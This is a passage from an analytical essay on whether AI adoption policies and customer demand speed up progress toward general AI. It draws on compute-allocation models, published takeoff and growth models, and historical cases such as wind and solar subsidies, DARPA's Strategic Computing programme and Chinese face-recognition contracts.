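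Serving customers takes little away from research if the chips would otherwise stand idle, as many do in Chinese data centres. The same is true of chips that are too old or too scattered across sites to suit training but can still serve customers. Subsidised demand for small models that run on these chips might add revenue and take almost nothing from research.

A single firm can also escape the shortage by outbidding others. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. That left plenty for a rich laboratory to buy, though the hourly price of chip time rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. But if the two leading laboratories start with a fifth of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, they will hold about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast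 as factories make chips, and a sale that wins more chips for one laboratory will leave fewer for another.

### Data, people and tools

Applications produce data on what users ask for, where a system fails and how people correct it. Cunningham and colleagues include data among the inputs that could limit AI capabilities. They also cite an argument that a data shortage may never matter, because better algorithms mostly let models get more out of the same data. If that is right, data from applications will add little to general progress.

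The argument that data from use speeds general progress is strongest for physical work, much of which nobody has written down. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic simulation of AI automation, leaves out data and warns that this could make its forecasts too optimistic, especially for tasks that involve physical experiments or a body acting in the world. Korea plans to record how workers and robots move in thirteen manufacturers' plants, which would supply such data. Collecting sector data can also slow general work if it diverts engineers and chips to cleaning hospital or factory records that teach a model nothing outside that sector.

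Policy can also change where skilled people work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes AI researchers as the scarcest and most valuable labour in a frontier company. Companies compete hard for them, and Epoch AI reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally courted leading researchers with enormous pay offers. If a subsidy gives application firms enough money to hire such people, general research loses some of its best researchers, and training replacements takes years.

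Most adoption work doesn't need AI researchers. Fitting a model into a hospital's records system takes software engineers and people who know hospitals, few of whom would otherwise be designing new training methods. Adoption policy is more likely to draw researchers away from general work when it pays for new sector models, as Korea's factory programme did, than when it pays for the use of existing ones. Over time, a larger AI industry may attract more students to the field, some of whom will end up in general research.

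Losing a researcher could slow progress more as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues describe a bottleneck in which AI agents can do part of a research project but lack, for example, the taste to choose good problems. As agents do more of the remaining work, progress depends more on the few people who choose the problems. Losing one of them would no longer slow progress if agents learned to choose good problems too.

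Coding tools differ from most applications because better ones help to build the next model. Cunningham and colleagues state exactly when such help feeds on itself. Let e₁ be the percentage by which the discovery of new algorithmic improvements speeds up when algorithms are already 1 per cent better. Let e₂ be the percentage by which capability rises with the same 1 per cent, and e₃ the percentage by which discovery speeds up when capability rises by 1 per cent. With compute and staff held constant, progress accelerates by itself if

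e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1.

Suppose e₁ is 0.4, e₂ is 0.8 and e₃ is 0.5. The sum is 0.8, so progress slows unless people and chips keep increasing. If better models also brought in revenue that immediately bought research chips, that would add another term to the sum, and a term of 0.3 would raise it above 1. Demand for applications could therefore help progress accelerate even if neither revenue nor coding tools could sustain an acceleration alone.

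In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues judged that progress had not reached this point. They estimated that research productivity was rising by about 9 per cent for each unit of capability and that this figure was growing, but their condition requires 15 per cent. The estimate draws on the gains that engineers report from coding agents. They also warn that AI might get better at the tasks that improve AI without getting much better at other valuable work. In that case, faster AI research would bring general AI closer by less than the pace of research suggested.

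Paying customers fund coding agents and expose their faults, and software companies want much the same abilities from them as AI researchers do. But a developer may not need outside customers, since it can build coding agents for its own use. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep their most advanced systems for internal research, partly because selling them would also equip rivals, and note that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Outside demand could even slow research, since research agents and customers' agents run on the same chips.

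### A small model of serving and research

The first two channels, revenue and the competition for chips, can be combined in a small model. Its numbers are invented and only illustrate the mechanism. A firm has C units of compute this year and uses a share s of them to serve customers. Research gets the rest, (1 − s)C. Next year the firm has K + m·s·C units, where K is what outside funds buy and m is the number of units bought with the earnings from each unit that served customers. If the firm keeps the same split, next year's research compute is

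R = (1 − s)(K + m·s·C).

Raising s leaves the firm with more chips next year but gives research a smaller part of them. Taking the derivative with respect to s shows that R rises only if

m·C·(1 − 2s) > K.

Once customers use half the chips, serving more of them cannot raise R, however much they pay, because 1 − 2s is no longer positive. If K is at least m·C, serving even the first customer lowers R. So the more money backers provide, the less serving customers helps research.

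In this example, C = 100, K = 40 and m = 1. The last column shows the result if the firm can obtain at most 60 units next year, however much money it has.

| Share serving customers | Research compute this year | Total compute next year | Research compute next year | Same, with total capped at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 70 | 49 | 42 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 80 | 48 | 36 |

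Without the cap, raising the share from 0.2 to 0.3 adds one unit of research next year but removes ten this year. Raising it to 0.4 removes another ten this year and eliminates next year's gain. The firm shrinks in every row, which no frontier laboratory would accept, but doubling both K and m would let it grow without changing the best share.

Over the long run, serving customers increases research compute only if they pay more than the cost of replacing the chips that serve them. Suppose that outside funds buy K units of compute each period, customers get a share s of all chips, and their payments are m times the replacement cost of those chips. If K, m and s stay the same for many years and m·s is below 1, research compute settles at K(1 − s)/(1 − m·s). With K at 40, research compute is always 40 units when m = 1, because customers pay exactly for the chips that serve them and outside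 funds pay for research. When m = 1.5, raising the customers' share from a fifth to two fifths increases research compute from 46 units to 60. When m = 0.5, the same increase in share reduces it from 36 to 30.

A higher price therefore affects research very differently from a higher volume. Suppose each unit of compute that serves customers brings in 3, of which 1 covers the firm's other bills. The firm reinvests half of the rest, and a new unit costs 1, so m = 1. A subsidy that lets the firm charge 4 raises m to 1.5. If customers still use a fifth of the chips, research compute stays at 80 this year and rises from 48 to 56 next year. A subsidy that instead doubles the customers' share at the old price cuts research compute to 60 this year and leaves it at 48 next year.

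The US government's one-dollar deals for ChatGPT make m almost zero. R is then about (1 − s)K, so every chip that serves federal agencies is one fewer for research, unless the agencies later pay more. Unpaid use is common in the consumer market too. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, $4.5 billion of the $8 billion that OpenAI spent on running its models served paying users.

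With total compute capped at 60 units, raising customers' share of the chips from a fifth to two fifths cuts next year's research compute from 48 to 36. Without the cap, next year's research compute would not have changed. The higher price also stops helping, because at m = 1.5 the firm could afford 70 units but can get only 60. The best customer share falls from 0.3 to 0.2, where the firm can just pay for all the chips it can get. With Gan's exponent, the drop from 48 to 36 slows progress by about 13 per cent. To make up for it, better tools would have to make each remaining unit of research compute a third more productive.

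A policy that speeds up research still does so when scarcity only raises the price of chips. If chips cost 30 per cent more, the firm buys 23 per cent fewer with both its outside funds and its earnings. This slows research at every split, but the best share stays at 0.3. The policy's effect reverses only if the firm cannot buy more chips at any price, and a Chinese developer facing export controls is closer to that position than an American one. The same adoption subsidy could therefore speed up research in the United States and slow it in China.

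### How published growth models treat the same links

*GATE* models the world economy. Investment buys chips and better algorithms, which allow larger training runs and automate more tasks. Automation raises output, part of which pays for further investment. In the model, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest and how to divide compute between training and running models, to maximize a representative household's consumption over time.

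In GATE, more spending always buys more chips, but at a rising price. The cost of expanding the compute stock grows more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, since a chip plant takes roughly two years to build. GATE therefore falls between the small model's two cases, one in which the price of chips is constant and one in which their supply is capped.

In GATE, a model that uses more computing steps on a hard problem can match one that had more training. In one example, a system given 100 times the usual running compute performs as if its training run had been ten times larger. Data centres built to serve customers can therefore also raise the best performance available. This substitution has limits, and some tasks remain out of reach without a larger training run.

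The researcher Tom Davidson argued that demand could act more abruptly. His slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe a loop in which better AI automates more tasks, which raises its economic impact, which attracts investment, which pays for better AI. Davidson (2023), in *Takeoff speeds report*, argued that governments, militaries and technology companies would at some point "wake up" to the value of AI and invest as fast as they could. That would happen at the latest when AI was producing the value, but probably earlier, after impressive demonstrations, so the investment could come before factories and hospitals adopted AI.

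Davidson expected production, more than willingness to pay, to limit the number of chips after that moment. He guessed that production would grow by about 22 per cent a year, after considering, among other things, munitions output in the Second World War, which mostly grew by 20 to 45 per cent a year, and the time it takes to build a chip plant. He called the numbers "wild guesses". They lead to a version of the capped case, in which a further rise in demand mostly raises the price of chips. He left out this price effect.

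By this account, investors have largely woken up to AI already. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching 1 trillion dollars a year in 2026, by Epoch AI's figures, and the largest cloud companies' investment was growing by about 70 per cent a year. Supply has so far grown faster than Davidson guessed, although these figures measure spending rather than the number of chips. If investors already believe in AI, an adoption policy can do little to persuade them, and its effect on research depends on who gets new chips.

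Davidson's full model has separate equations for producing goods and services, for hardware research and for software research, each using capital, labour and compute. Using his best guesses, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years between AI that could automate 20 per cent of cognitive work and AI that could automate all of it. Because automation speeds up research, applications contribute to general progress through the tools they produce as well as the money they bring in.

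Gan's model leaves out the investment that customer demand brings in. Its compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratory sells, so moving a chip from customers to capability research always speeds progress. That assumption suits Gan's purpose, which was to study who should pay for safety research, but anyone who used the model to judge adoption policy would see only how adoption takes compute away from research.

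The models differ sharply in which of the five channels they contain:

| Channel | *GATE* | Davidson | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue buys compute | Growth in the whole economy pays for it | Investment jumps after the "wake-up" | No |
| Customers and research share chips | Yes, a planner divides them | Yes, production and research share them | Yes |
| Data from use | No | No | No |
| Movement of talent | No, only research spending counts | Total labour grows at a fixed rate | No |
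| AI speeds AI research | Not separately | Yes | Yes, up to tenfold |

The small model covers only the first two rows and simplifies both. It treats K as independent of customers, though investors put more money into firms whose revenue is growing. If each unit that served customers also attracted enough investment to buy another half unit, m would effectively be 1.5 instead of 1. The model also keeps m constant, though the next customer may pay less than the last and an AI model's earnings fade within months. Finally, it assumes the firm buys chips after earning the money, whereas Anthropic committed itself years ahead. If demand fell, those chips would be available for research until the firm ran short of money to pay for them.

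Neither the small model nor GATE includes competing firms, and GATE has no market prices. A laboratory that turned customers away to save chips for research would lose many of them, and their revenue, to a competitor.

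## Have adoption policies produced fundamental advances in the past?

Nobody has measured how strongly demand for applications speeds up research on general AI, but economists have studied the same link in older technologies. In the best-studied cases, adoption policies spread a technology quickly and made existing designs cheaper and more reliable. There is much less evidence that they led inventors to new designs. Researchers usually judge an invention's importance by how often later patents cite it, which is a rough measure because many advances are never patented.

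### Demand and invention in American factories

Hötte (2021), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, compared push and pull across 307 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012. She connects the industries in two networks, a market network based on which industries buy goods from each other and an innovation network based on which industries' patents cite each other. She counts only links that make up at least 5 per cent of an industry's purchases, sales or citations.

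Suppose computer makers' patents often cite those of chip makers. If push matters, a burst of chip patents should lead to more computer patents and higher computer sales some years later. If pull matters, higher computer sales should lead to more patents for computers and for the chips inside them. Hötte tested both ideas with data at five-year intervals, adjusting for wages, investment, energy use and other factors.

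Industries sold more and patented more after the industries whose patents they cited became more inventive, which is a push effect. Pull effects did not appear, since neither an industry's own growth nor its customers' growth led to more patents. Chips and computers fit this pattern. In 1977–82 they ranked third and fifth of the 307 industries for patents, but neither was among the ten largest by output. Chips joined the ten largest around 2000 and computers about a decade later.

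Industries that innovate heavily were a partial exception, with weak signs that market growth and invention drove each other. AI is more like those industries than like paper mills.

Demand-pull theory is about the sales inventors expect, whereas Hötte's regressions use sales that have already happened. If a chip designer foresaw the personal computer and filed patents before computer sales grew, those patents would have counted as evidence of push in her regressions. Her main statistical method also fails a standard check in every version of the main regression, although other methods gave broadly similar results. Earlier studies she cites disagree with one another. One found that manufacturing output drove innovation and not the reverse, while another could not separate push from pull.

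Her result is only indirect evidence about AI. Her data stop in 2012, before the boom in deep learning, and exclude the software industry, where most AI development takes place. Patents record inventions but contain little information about how people use them, and AI laboratories often publish their advances or keep them secret instead of patenting them. She also does not isolate the effect of government policy, since an industry's sales can grow for many reasons.

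### What subsidised markets did for wind and solar power

Wind power in California comes closer to a test of adoption policy because governments created almost all of the demand. A 1978 federal law required utilities to buy electricity from small producers, and federal and state governments added tax credits and contracts with guaranteed prices. Wind power cost about ten times the wholesale price of electricity, but this help brought the average project close to breaking even. Investors put more than 5 billion dollars into nearly two gigawatts of turbines between 1980 and 1995. California had over 90 per cent of the world market in the early years, so Nemet could largely ignore demand from elsewhere.

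Nemet (2007), a thesis with detailed data, separately examines whether the policies spread turbines, taught operators to run them better and encouraged inventors. They clearly spread turbines, and operators learned a great deal. The capacity factor, which is a turbine's output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year, rose ninefold between the early 1980s and the late 1990s. That improvement explains 57 per cent of a tenfold fall in the cost of California's wind electricity between 1983 and 1994. Three large operators improved even in years when they installed no new turbines, so better machines cannot account for all of the improvement.

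Inventors, however, filed few highly cited wind patents during the boom of 1982–91. Nemet identified 73 wind patents that other patents cited at least five times within five years. Inventors filed 71 per cent of them before 1981, when the first wind project opened, and only five during the boom. Almost all of the decline was in patents for alternatives to the three-bladed turbine that became standard, such as machines that turn on a vertical axis.

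Nemet suggests that this convergence on one design left little room for radical alternatives. Inventors also had reason to doubt that the subsidies would last long enough to reward work that might take years. But the government cut research funding as it introduced the subsidies. Federal spending on renewable energy research fell from 2.1 billion dollars in 1979 to less than 0.4 billion in 1990, in 2002 prices, and Nemet counts this among the likely causes of the decline in important patents. The California case is therefore weak evidence about what strong adoption policy would do alongside strong research funding.

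Refinement still achieved a great deal, since the tenfold fall in cost required no radical change of design. But progress could be slow. Engineers correctly predicted that turbines would need to exceed one megawatt to compete with conventional power stations, but manufacturers took three decades to build them that large.

Heavy research spending did not guarantee success either. The US government's budget for wind research from 1975 to 1988 was twenty times Denmark's, yet by 1990 the Danes were building better turbines (Sovacool 2012). Sovacool credits Denmark's decentralised research, in which people shared information and experimented in the field, whereas the American programmes were centralised and hierarchical. Users and builders can evidently help develop a technology when researchers learn from them, but a subsidy alone does not ensure that researchers will.

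*The Two Faces of Market Support* (Hoppmann, Peters and colleagues, 2013) examines why firms choose refinement, using the solar industry as a case. It draws on interviews with 24 managers at nine panel makers in Europe, the United States, China and Japan, and with 16 industry experts. The study focuses on 2004 to 2010, when subsidies created most of the world's demand for panels. It counts spending on research and demonstration as "exploration", and spending on factories and production as "exploitation".

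Market growth raised exploration in absolute terms. Firms with established silicon technology spent part of their higher income on research, while start-ups with newer designs found it easier to raise venture capital. Hoppmann and colleagues therefore reject Nemet's suggestion, made about wind, that a booming market makes firms cut exploration. But established firms increased exploitation faster than exploration. Among 25 listed silicon manufacturers, average research spending fell from 5.1 per cent of sales in 2005 to 1.5 per cent in 2010. A firm whose sales grew tenfold could have had the same fall and still roughly tripled its research budget. The 2005 average is unreliable, however, because research spending varied enormously between firms that year.

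Managers attributed the shift partly to high profits, which left them feeling little need to innovate, and partly to specialised suppliers, who sold ready-made production equipment that incorporated their own research. The main conflict was over staff rather than money. The chief operating officer of one firm said that staff had left technology development to help build factories. Growth also made it harder for new designs to compete, because established producers kept cutting costs through scale and entrants needed ever larger factories to match them. The evidence consists largely of managers' accounts of their own decisions, with no comparison group of firms outside the boom.

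In the analogy with AI, today's large language models would be the established design, and subsidised adoption would probably favour firms that already sell them over firms trying something different. This narrower search would do little harm if improved versions of those models can reach general AI, and the additional research money would help, but the same policy could delay general AI if it needs a different approach. *Technology Life-Cycles in the Energy Sector* (Huenteler et al.) traced patent citations from 1963 to 2009 and found that inventors in solar power moved from new products to new production processes, while those in wind power moved from one part of the turbine to another. There is no strong reason to expect AI to follow either path exactly.

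### Why users and inventors wait for each other

In 1995, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the best theoretical argument for adoption policy, which concerns general-purpose technologies such as steam engines, electric motors and semiconductors. These technologies spread to many sectors, keep improving and become more valuable as users invent ways to apply them. An electric motor was worth more to a factory once engineers had redesigned the building around it, and each redesigned factory gave motor makers more reason to improve their product. Each side's work benefits the other, but neither receives the full value of its own effort, so both invest too little.

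In a hypothetical example, a developer can spend 10 to improve a general model. A hospital and a factory can each spend 4 to reorganise their work around the better model, which would then be worth 12 to each of them. The developer charges each customer half that value, or 6. If everyone goes ahead, the developer earns 12 in fees, and all three make a profit of 2. But if the developer expects only the hospital to reorganise, it would earn 6 on a cost of 10, so it doesn't improve the model. Without a better model, neither user has any reason to reorganise. It is therefore possible that none of them invests, although each would gain if all three did.

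Either kind of policy could get them to act. The government could promise to buy the better model for both users, or it could give the developer 5, which would make the project worthwhile with the hospital alone. The factory could then follow because the better model would exist. Another problem arises if the developer can charge each user only a third of the value. It would earn only 8 from the two users combined, so it wouldn't invest, even though the project would create 6 more than it costs. The theory therefore justifies public support for general-purpose technologies, but it doesn't favour pull over push.

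Iori, Martinelli and Mina (2021), in *The direction of technical change in AI and the trajectory effects*, cite evidence that AI was starting to behave like a general-purpose technology. Even so, the deadlock in the example does not describe frontier AI today well, since investors have not waited for users to reorganise. Hospitals and small manufacturers may still be waiting because they lack money, skills or suitable products, and an adoption policy could help them most.

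Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues that great powers get ahead by spreading general-purpose technologies widely through their economies over several decades, which depends on a large supply of people with ordinary engineering skills. Many other accounts instead credit dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits. In the late nineteenth century, on Ding's account, the United States overtook Britain because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, even though Germany led in much of chemistry. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but never overtook the United States, which put computers to use more widely.

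Ding's argument, often cited in debates about AI, gives governments a good reason to promote adoption. But he explains which nations gain from a technology, not how fast the technology advances. His account of the cases could be right even if machine tools and computers would have improved just as fast with fewer American users. The further claim that adoption speeds invention depends on the feedback in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory, and the history of wind power suggests that this feedback can improve operation without producing many new designs.

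### Two AI programmes of the 1980s

Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, was an example of technology-push. Over ten years the trade ministry spent more than 50 billion yen on computers that would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. The researchers built working machines, but ordinary computers improved so fast that few customers had a reason to buy specialized ones. The project trained people and produced research, but it did not bring general machine intelligence much closer.

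It did alarm other governments. Britain started the Alvey programme, and in 1983 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began its Strategic Computing Initiative, on which it had spent about 1 billion dollars by 1993. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the standard history, describes plans for a machine that would perform ten billion instructions per second and "see, hear, speak, and think like a human".

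DARPA's managers disagreed about whether applications should lead the research. Robert Kahn, who directed the computing office and set the programme's early direction, thought technical progress was too uncertain for anyone to promise particular products. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate and Battle Management*, he considered naming them something of a fool's errand. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, was willing to name them and won Washington's support for the programme. *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, lists an assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army. These projects would give researchers in vision, speech, reasoning and chip design a common target. By 1985 DARPA was supporting 92 projects at 60 institutions,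 half of them in industry.

The applications helped to win the budget, but they did not produce general intelligence. By the late 1980s the programme was clearly going to miss that goal, and insiders blamed poor integration, organisation and communication. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, did not think AI was the next important wave and cut its funding deeply. *ARPA and SCI* suggests that the bottlenecks may have been impossible to overcome at the time. That seems right for computing power at least, since a cheap phone now far exceeds the planned speed, and the most capable AI models needed vastly more computing power to train. If so, neither technology push nor application pull could have met the goal in ten years.

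The programme still produced useful technology. Its robotic vehicle and a related project at Carnegie Mellon University combined cameras, laser scanners and inertial navigation, an approach that later driverless vehicles adopted. Roughly two decades after the programme began, DARPA held prize races for driverless cars, which were far more successful. Military demand had kept researchers working on a hard problem, but better computers and new methods also contributed much to the later success. Nobody can say how much later driverless cars would have arrived without the Army's project.

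The most impressive result was DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. A 1989 exercise had exposed serious weaknesses in how the US military planned the movement of troops and supplies. When the developers proposed DART in November 1990, as the United States was preparing for war with Iraq, officers asked for a prototype at once. It took eight weeks to build. Planners used it to schedule transport from Europe to Saudi Arabia and to revise the schedule when circumstances changed. By a widely repeated estimate, DART had saved as much money by 1995 as DARPA had spent on AI in the previous thirty years.

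Accounts of the wartime savings range from millions of dollars to billions, so that estimate should be treated with caution. Even if it is correct, it measures how much money DART saved, not how much it advanced AI. A team that delivers in eight weeks has to rely mainly on existing methods, so DART looks like a benefit of earlier research. More military planning software followed, and DART may still have helped later research by giving DARPA a success to cite when it asked for its next research budget.

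Iori and colleagues analysed 114,670 AI-related US patents from 1976 to 2019, tracing chains of citations to see which inventions shaped the field over the long run. They compared ordinary patents with the 929 that belonged to government bodies and the 3,597 whose owners acknowledged government funding. Both government groups were unusually influential, especially in the field's early phases, and the effect weakened as private incentives took over. The result held when the researchers used statistical methods designed to correct for the possibility that officials had simply backed the most promising areas.

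This evidence mostly supports push policies, which fund research directly, though the Department of Defense, by far the largest supporter, usually had a use in mind. Public money seems to have mattered most before a market existed, when adoption subsidies are hardest to use because there is little to adopt.

### Recent AI policies and the output of inventors

In *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues studied the effects of much more recent policies. They gathered about 1.6 million AI patent filings from 2006 to 2019 and identified when each of 42 countries began its first national AI policy. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in inventors' output after a policy began with the change over the same years in countries that had no policy yet. Because they followed the same inventors over time, fixed differences in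 talent or national culture could not explain the result.

After a policy began, inventors filed about 9 per cent fewer AI patents than expected from the comparison group, and each patent received about 30 per cent fewer citations on average. Output kept rising in both groups, so the policies were associated with slower growth, not a decline.

Liu and colleagues think the policies encouraged riskier work. They call a patent novel if no other patent filed in the same year closely resembles it. The share of such patents rose by 2.8 percentage points after a policy began, an increase of about a tenth over its usual level. Novel patents were about 30 per cent more likely than others to receive no citations, but nearly twice as likely to be among the most cited 0.1 per cent. A shift towards this kind of work would lower output at first and might raise it later, which economists call a J-curve.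 Output began to recover after about three years, and after eight years inventors in countries with policies produced more patents in the top 1 per cent for citations than expected from the comparison.

Several rival explanations fit the initial fall:

| Explanation | Evidence against it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Governments acted because they saw a slump coming | Output followed similar trends in both groups before the policies | Another change may have arrived at the same time as a policy |
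| National innovation weakened generally | Patents outside AI fell much less, and not significantly | AI may have met problems of its own |
| Inventors kept their work secret | Military AI patents did not change | Firms may hide commercial work that has no military use |
| Easy money made inventors lazy | Novel patents became more common | An unusual patent need not take much effort |
| New rules slowed inventors down | None for Europe, where some countries lost both output and novelty | Liu and colleagues accept this as a possible cause there |

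The late recovery is the weakest part of the case for a J-curve. The data end in 2019, so an eight-year effect can be estimated only from countries whose first policy dates from 2011. One of those is the United States, where Liu and colleagues count a robotics programme as the first AI policy. Deep learning took off in the following years, and American companies led much of it for reasons that had little to do with robotics grants. The rise in breakthrough patents may therefore reflect that boom instead of a delayed effect of government policy.

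The study is also a limited guide to adoption policy because most of the policies it covers are on the push side. Liu and colleagues describe them mainly as grants for public research, fellowships, collaborative networks and computing infrastructure, with some direct support for companies. Their results suggest that counting patents in the first few years is a poor way to judge such programmes. They do not show what would have happened if the same governments had spent the money on helping hospitals and factories use AI.

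## Does work on narrow systems carry over to general ones?

A system that matches faces for the police can help general AI only if something made for it is useful elsewhere. That might be the data, the algorithm, the engineers' experience or a company that goes on to attempt harder problems. Economists have studied this carry-over most carefully in Chinese face recognition, where the state bought narrow systems on a huge scale from firms that also sold to private customers.

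### What police contracts did for face-recognition firms

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, asked whether working for the police helped these firms make commercial products. A police contract can give a firm street video that no private company could collect. The firm can use the video, or an algorithm trained on it, to build software for shops. But the contract also occupies engineers who could have worked on commercial products, so the net effect could be positive or negative.

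The economists combined four sets of records. From company databases, they identified 7,837 Chinese makers of face-recognition AI. Among almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, they found 28,023 between these firms and local security agencies. Chinese firms must register new software and major upgrades with the industry ministry, so the economists could count each firm's products over time, and they used a neural network to sort the products by intended customer. They used local governments' purchases of high-resolution cameras to estimate how much video of faces each agency held. A contract counted as data-rich if the agency's prefecture, a unit below the province, had more cameras per person than the median at the time.

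They then used a triple-difference design, which adds a third comparison to the difference-in-differences method. The change in a firm's output after its first security contract, relative to other firms, mixes the value of the data with everything else a police contract brings, such as money, reputation and contacts. To remove those, they subtracted the change at firms whose first contract was data-scarce. As a regression, this is

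yᵢₜ = Σ β₁ₖ (Aᵢₜₖ × Dᵢ) + Σ β₂ₖ Aᵢₜₖ + αₜ + γᵢ + εᵢₜ.

Here yᵢₜ is the number of commercial products that firm i has released by half-year t. Aᵢₜₖ equals 1 if the firm is k half-years from its first contract in half-year t, and Dᵢ equals 1 if that contract was data-rich. γᵢ accounts for the firm's permanent characteristics, αₜ accounts for whatever affected all firms in half-year t, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficients β₁ₖ measure the extra effect of a data-rich contract.

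Three years after a data-scarce contract, firms had released about 5.8 more commercial products than they otherwise would have. After a data-rich contract, the gain was about 1.9 products larger (margin of error roughly 0.8 to 2.9), which is a fifth of what these firms had produced before their contracts. This extra gain grew unevenly. It was 1.0 after one year but only 0.5, and statistically indistinguishable from zero, six months later. Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 more government products, so the police work did not displace the commercial work.

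Firms did not receive data-rich contracts at random. Those that got them were older and had already released 27 products on average, against 21 for the others. The regression removes permanent differences between firms, however, and the two groups' output had followed similar paths before the contracts. Prefectures with many cameras may also be richer or offer better connections. The result held when the economists adjusted for local income and the contract's value, and when they left out Beijing, Shanghai and contracts in a firm's home province. It also held for subsidiaries of groups that already had a government contract, for which another contract is weaker evidence of quality.

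The weakest point in the evidence is that Beraja and colleagues inferred firms' access to data from the number of cameras and never observed any data being transferred. A firm working with a larger camera network may learn more on the job, even if it keeps none of the video. They tested one version of this explanation by accounting for firms' earlier experience with data-storage and data-management software, and the estimate barely changed. They also treat video and the algorithms trained on it as interchangeable, so the study cannot show which of them the firms reused.

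*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) looked at contracts that security agencies signed soon after political unrest in their area. Within two years of winning one, firms released about ten more products, an increase of almost half, and about five of the ten were commercial. This figure is larger than the earlier study's because it includes all the effects of a contract, while the earlier study isolated the extra benefit of data. Unrest might have coincided with local booms, so the researchers also used the weather to predict unrest and found similar results. Face-recognition firms without contracts did not release fewer products.

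All these figures count similar products. A firm that could track pedestrians across street cameras could also track shoppers through a store. Even the most demanding product the economists examined separately was face recognition in moving video. In *AI-tocracy* they describe the new products as generally "micro-inventions", meaning improvements within an established technology. The studies are good evidence that public demand plus public data can spread a narrow skill to new customers, but they don't measure general capability.

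Even that result may not extend to hospitals or factories. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) reports that institutional and technical obstacles were still keeping Chinese government data from private firms in other sectors. Police video was an unusually easy case because the agencies needed the firms to process it.

### The vision firms after ChatGPT

Chinese computer-vision firms, the most prominent of which were SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk, raised 4.5 billion dollars in venture capital between 2016 and 2018, more than those of any other country, according to Computer Weekly's *China lags the US in computer vision*. Singer and Sheehan write that many in the Communist Party came to believe China had largely caught up with the United States in key areas of AI. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 ended that belief.

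Success in narrow AI did not make these four firms leaders in general AI, although they had money, engineers and years of experience in training neural networks. The leaders include DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models. SenseTime was slow to adapt to large models and reorganised itself around generative AI only in December 2024, according to Caixin Global (2025). Megvii and Yitu both gave up plans to list their shares in Shanghai. CloudWalk listed there in 2022 and later built its own large models, but did not become a leader.

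SenseTime eventually made the change. SenseTime (2026) reported that generative AI brought in 2.33 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, nearly 80 per cent of its revenue, while computer vision brought in about 17 per cent. It also reported that its new models matched or beat Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek on several benchmarks. Many of those models work with images, video or physical space, where a vision company's experience should help most. The business was still losing money by SenseTime's own adjusted measure. The Standard's *China’s SenseTime posts first profit of 617 million yuan since listing* (2026) reports that the overall profit came with gains on its stakes in other AI companies that had gone public.

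Skilled people carried over to general AI more readily than products did. Yan Junjie was a vice-president of SenseTime before founding MiniMax, one of China's better-known developers of general models. Zhang Xiangyu led research at Megvii before becoming chief scientist at StepFun, another such developer. Both had learned to train large neural networks in the vision industry, but two examples are not enough to tell how many others moved or what they would have done without the vision boom.

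The four firms' slow start is weak evidence against carry-over, because they had other problems. The United States restricted their access to American technology from 2019. Computer Weekly found that the restrictions had not threatened the firms' survival, and that the larger problem was a nearly saturated surveillance market. Their sales were therefore slowing when the language-model era began, and firms with healthier narrow businesses might have switched to language models faster.

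Some observers suspect that police demand also kept Chinese researchers away from language research. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that more than half the papers Chinese teams published in 2020 were in computer vision and pattern recognition, and that natural language processing had a smaller share than in the United States, Britain, Germany or India. Vision made up about 32 per cent of AI papers on the main international preprint server that year. CSET's *Patent Landscape for Computer Vision* adds that, excluding vision research, the United States led in the most-cited 1 per cent of AI papers.

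These figures are consistent with diverted talent, but they don't establish it. China may have had strong vision researchers before the police became big customers, and students may have chosen vision because deep learning worked there first. If police demand was driving the boom, China's share of surveillance research would probably have grown faster than its share of vision research in general. A CSET study of English-language papers from 2015 to 2019, quoted in iHLS's *China is Global Leader in Major Surveillance Field*, found that the two shares grew at similar rates. *AI-tocracy* acknowledges that it could not test whether face recognition drew effort from other kinds of AI, since it studied only face-recognition firms. Settling the question would take a study that followed individual researchers between fields.

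### Industry models against general ones

Bloomberg's finance model, which GPT-4 generally beat, offers a more direct test because it can attempt the same tasks as a general model. Bloomberg trained it on about 700 billion tokens, or pieces of words, slightly more than half of them from financial documents. In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, Irsoy and colleagues (2023) compared it with general models of similar or larger size and found that it did better on financial tasks and about as well on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The financial data improved its financial skill, with little sign of a gain in general ability.

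Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared GPT-4 with Bloomberg's model. GPT-4 scored about 76 per cent on questions that require calculations from company reports, while Bloomberg's model scored 43. On judging whether a sentence from financial news was positive or negative, GPT-4 led by about 86 to 51. Bloomberg's model kept a small lead, about 61 to 57, at picking out the names of people, places and organisations in financial contracts. GPT-4 had far greater computing power, so we can't conclude from these scores that specialised data are useless.

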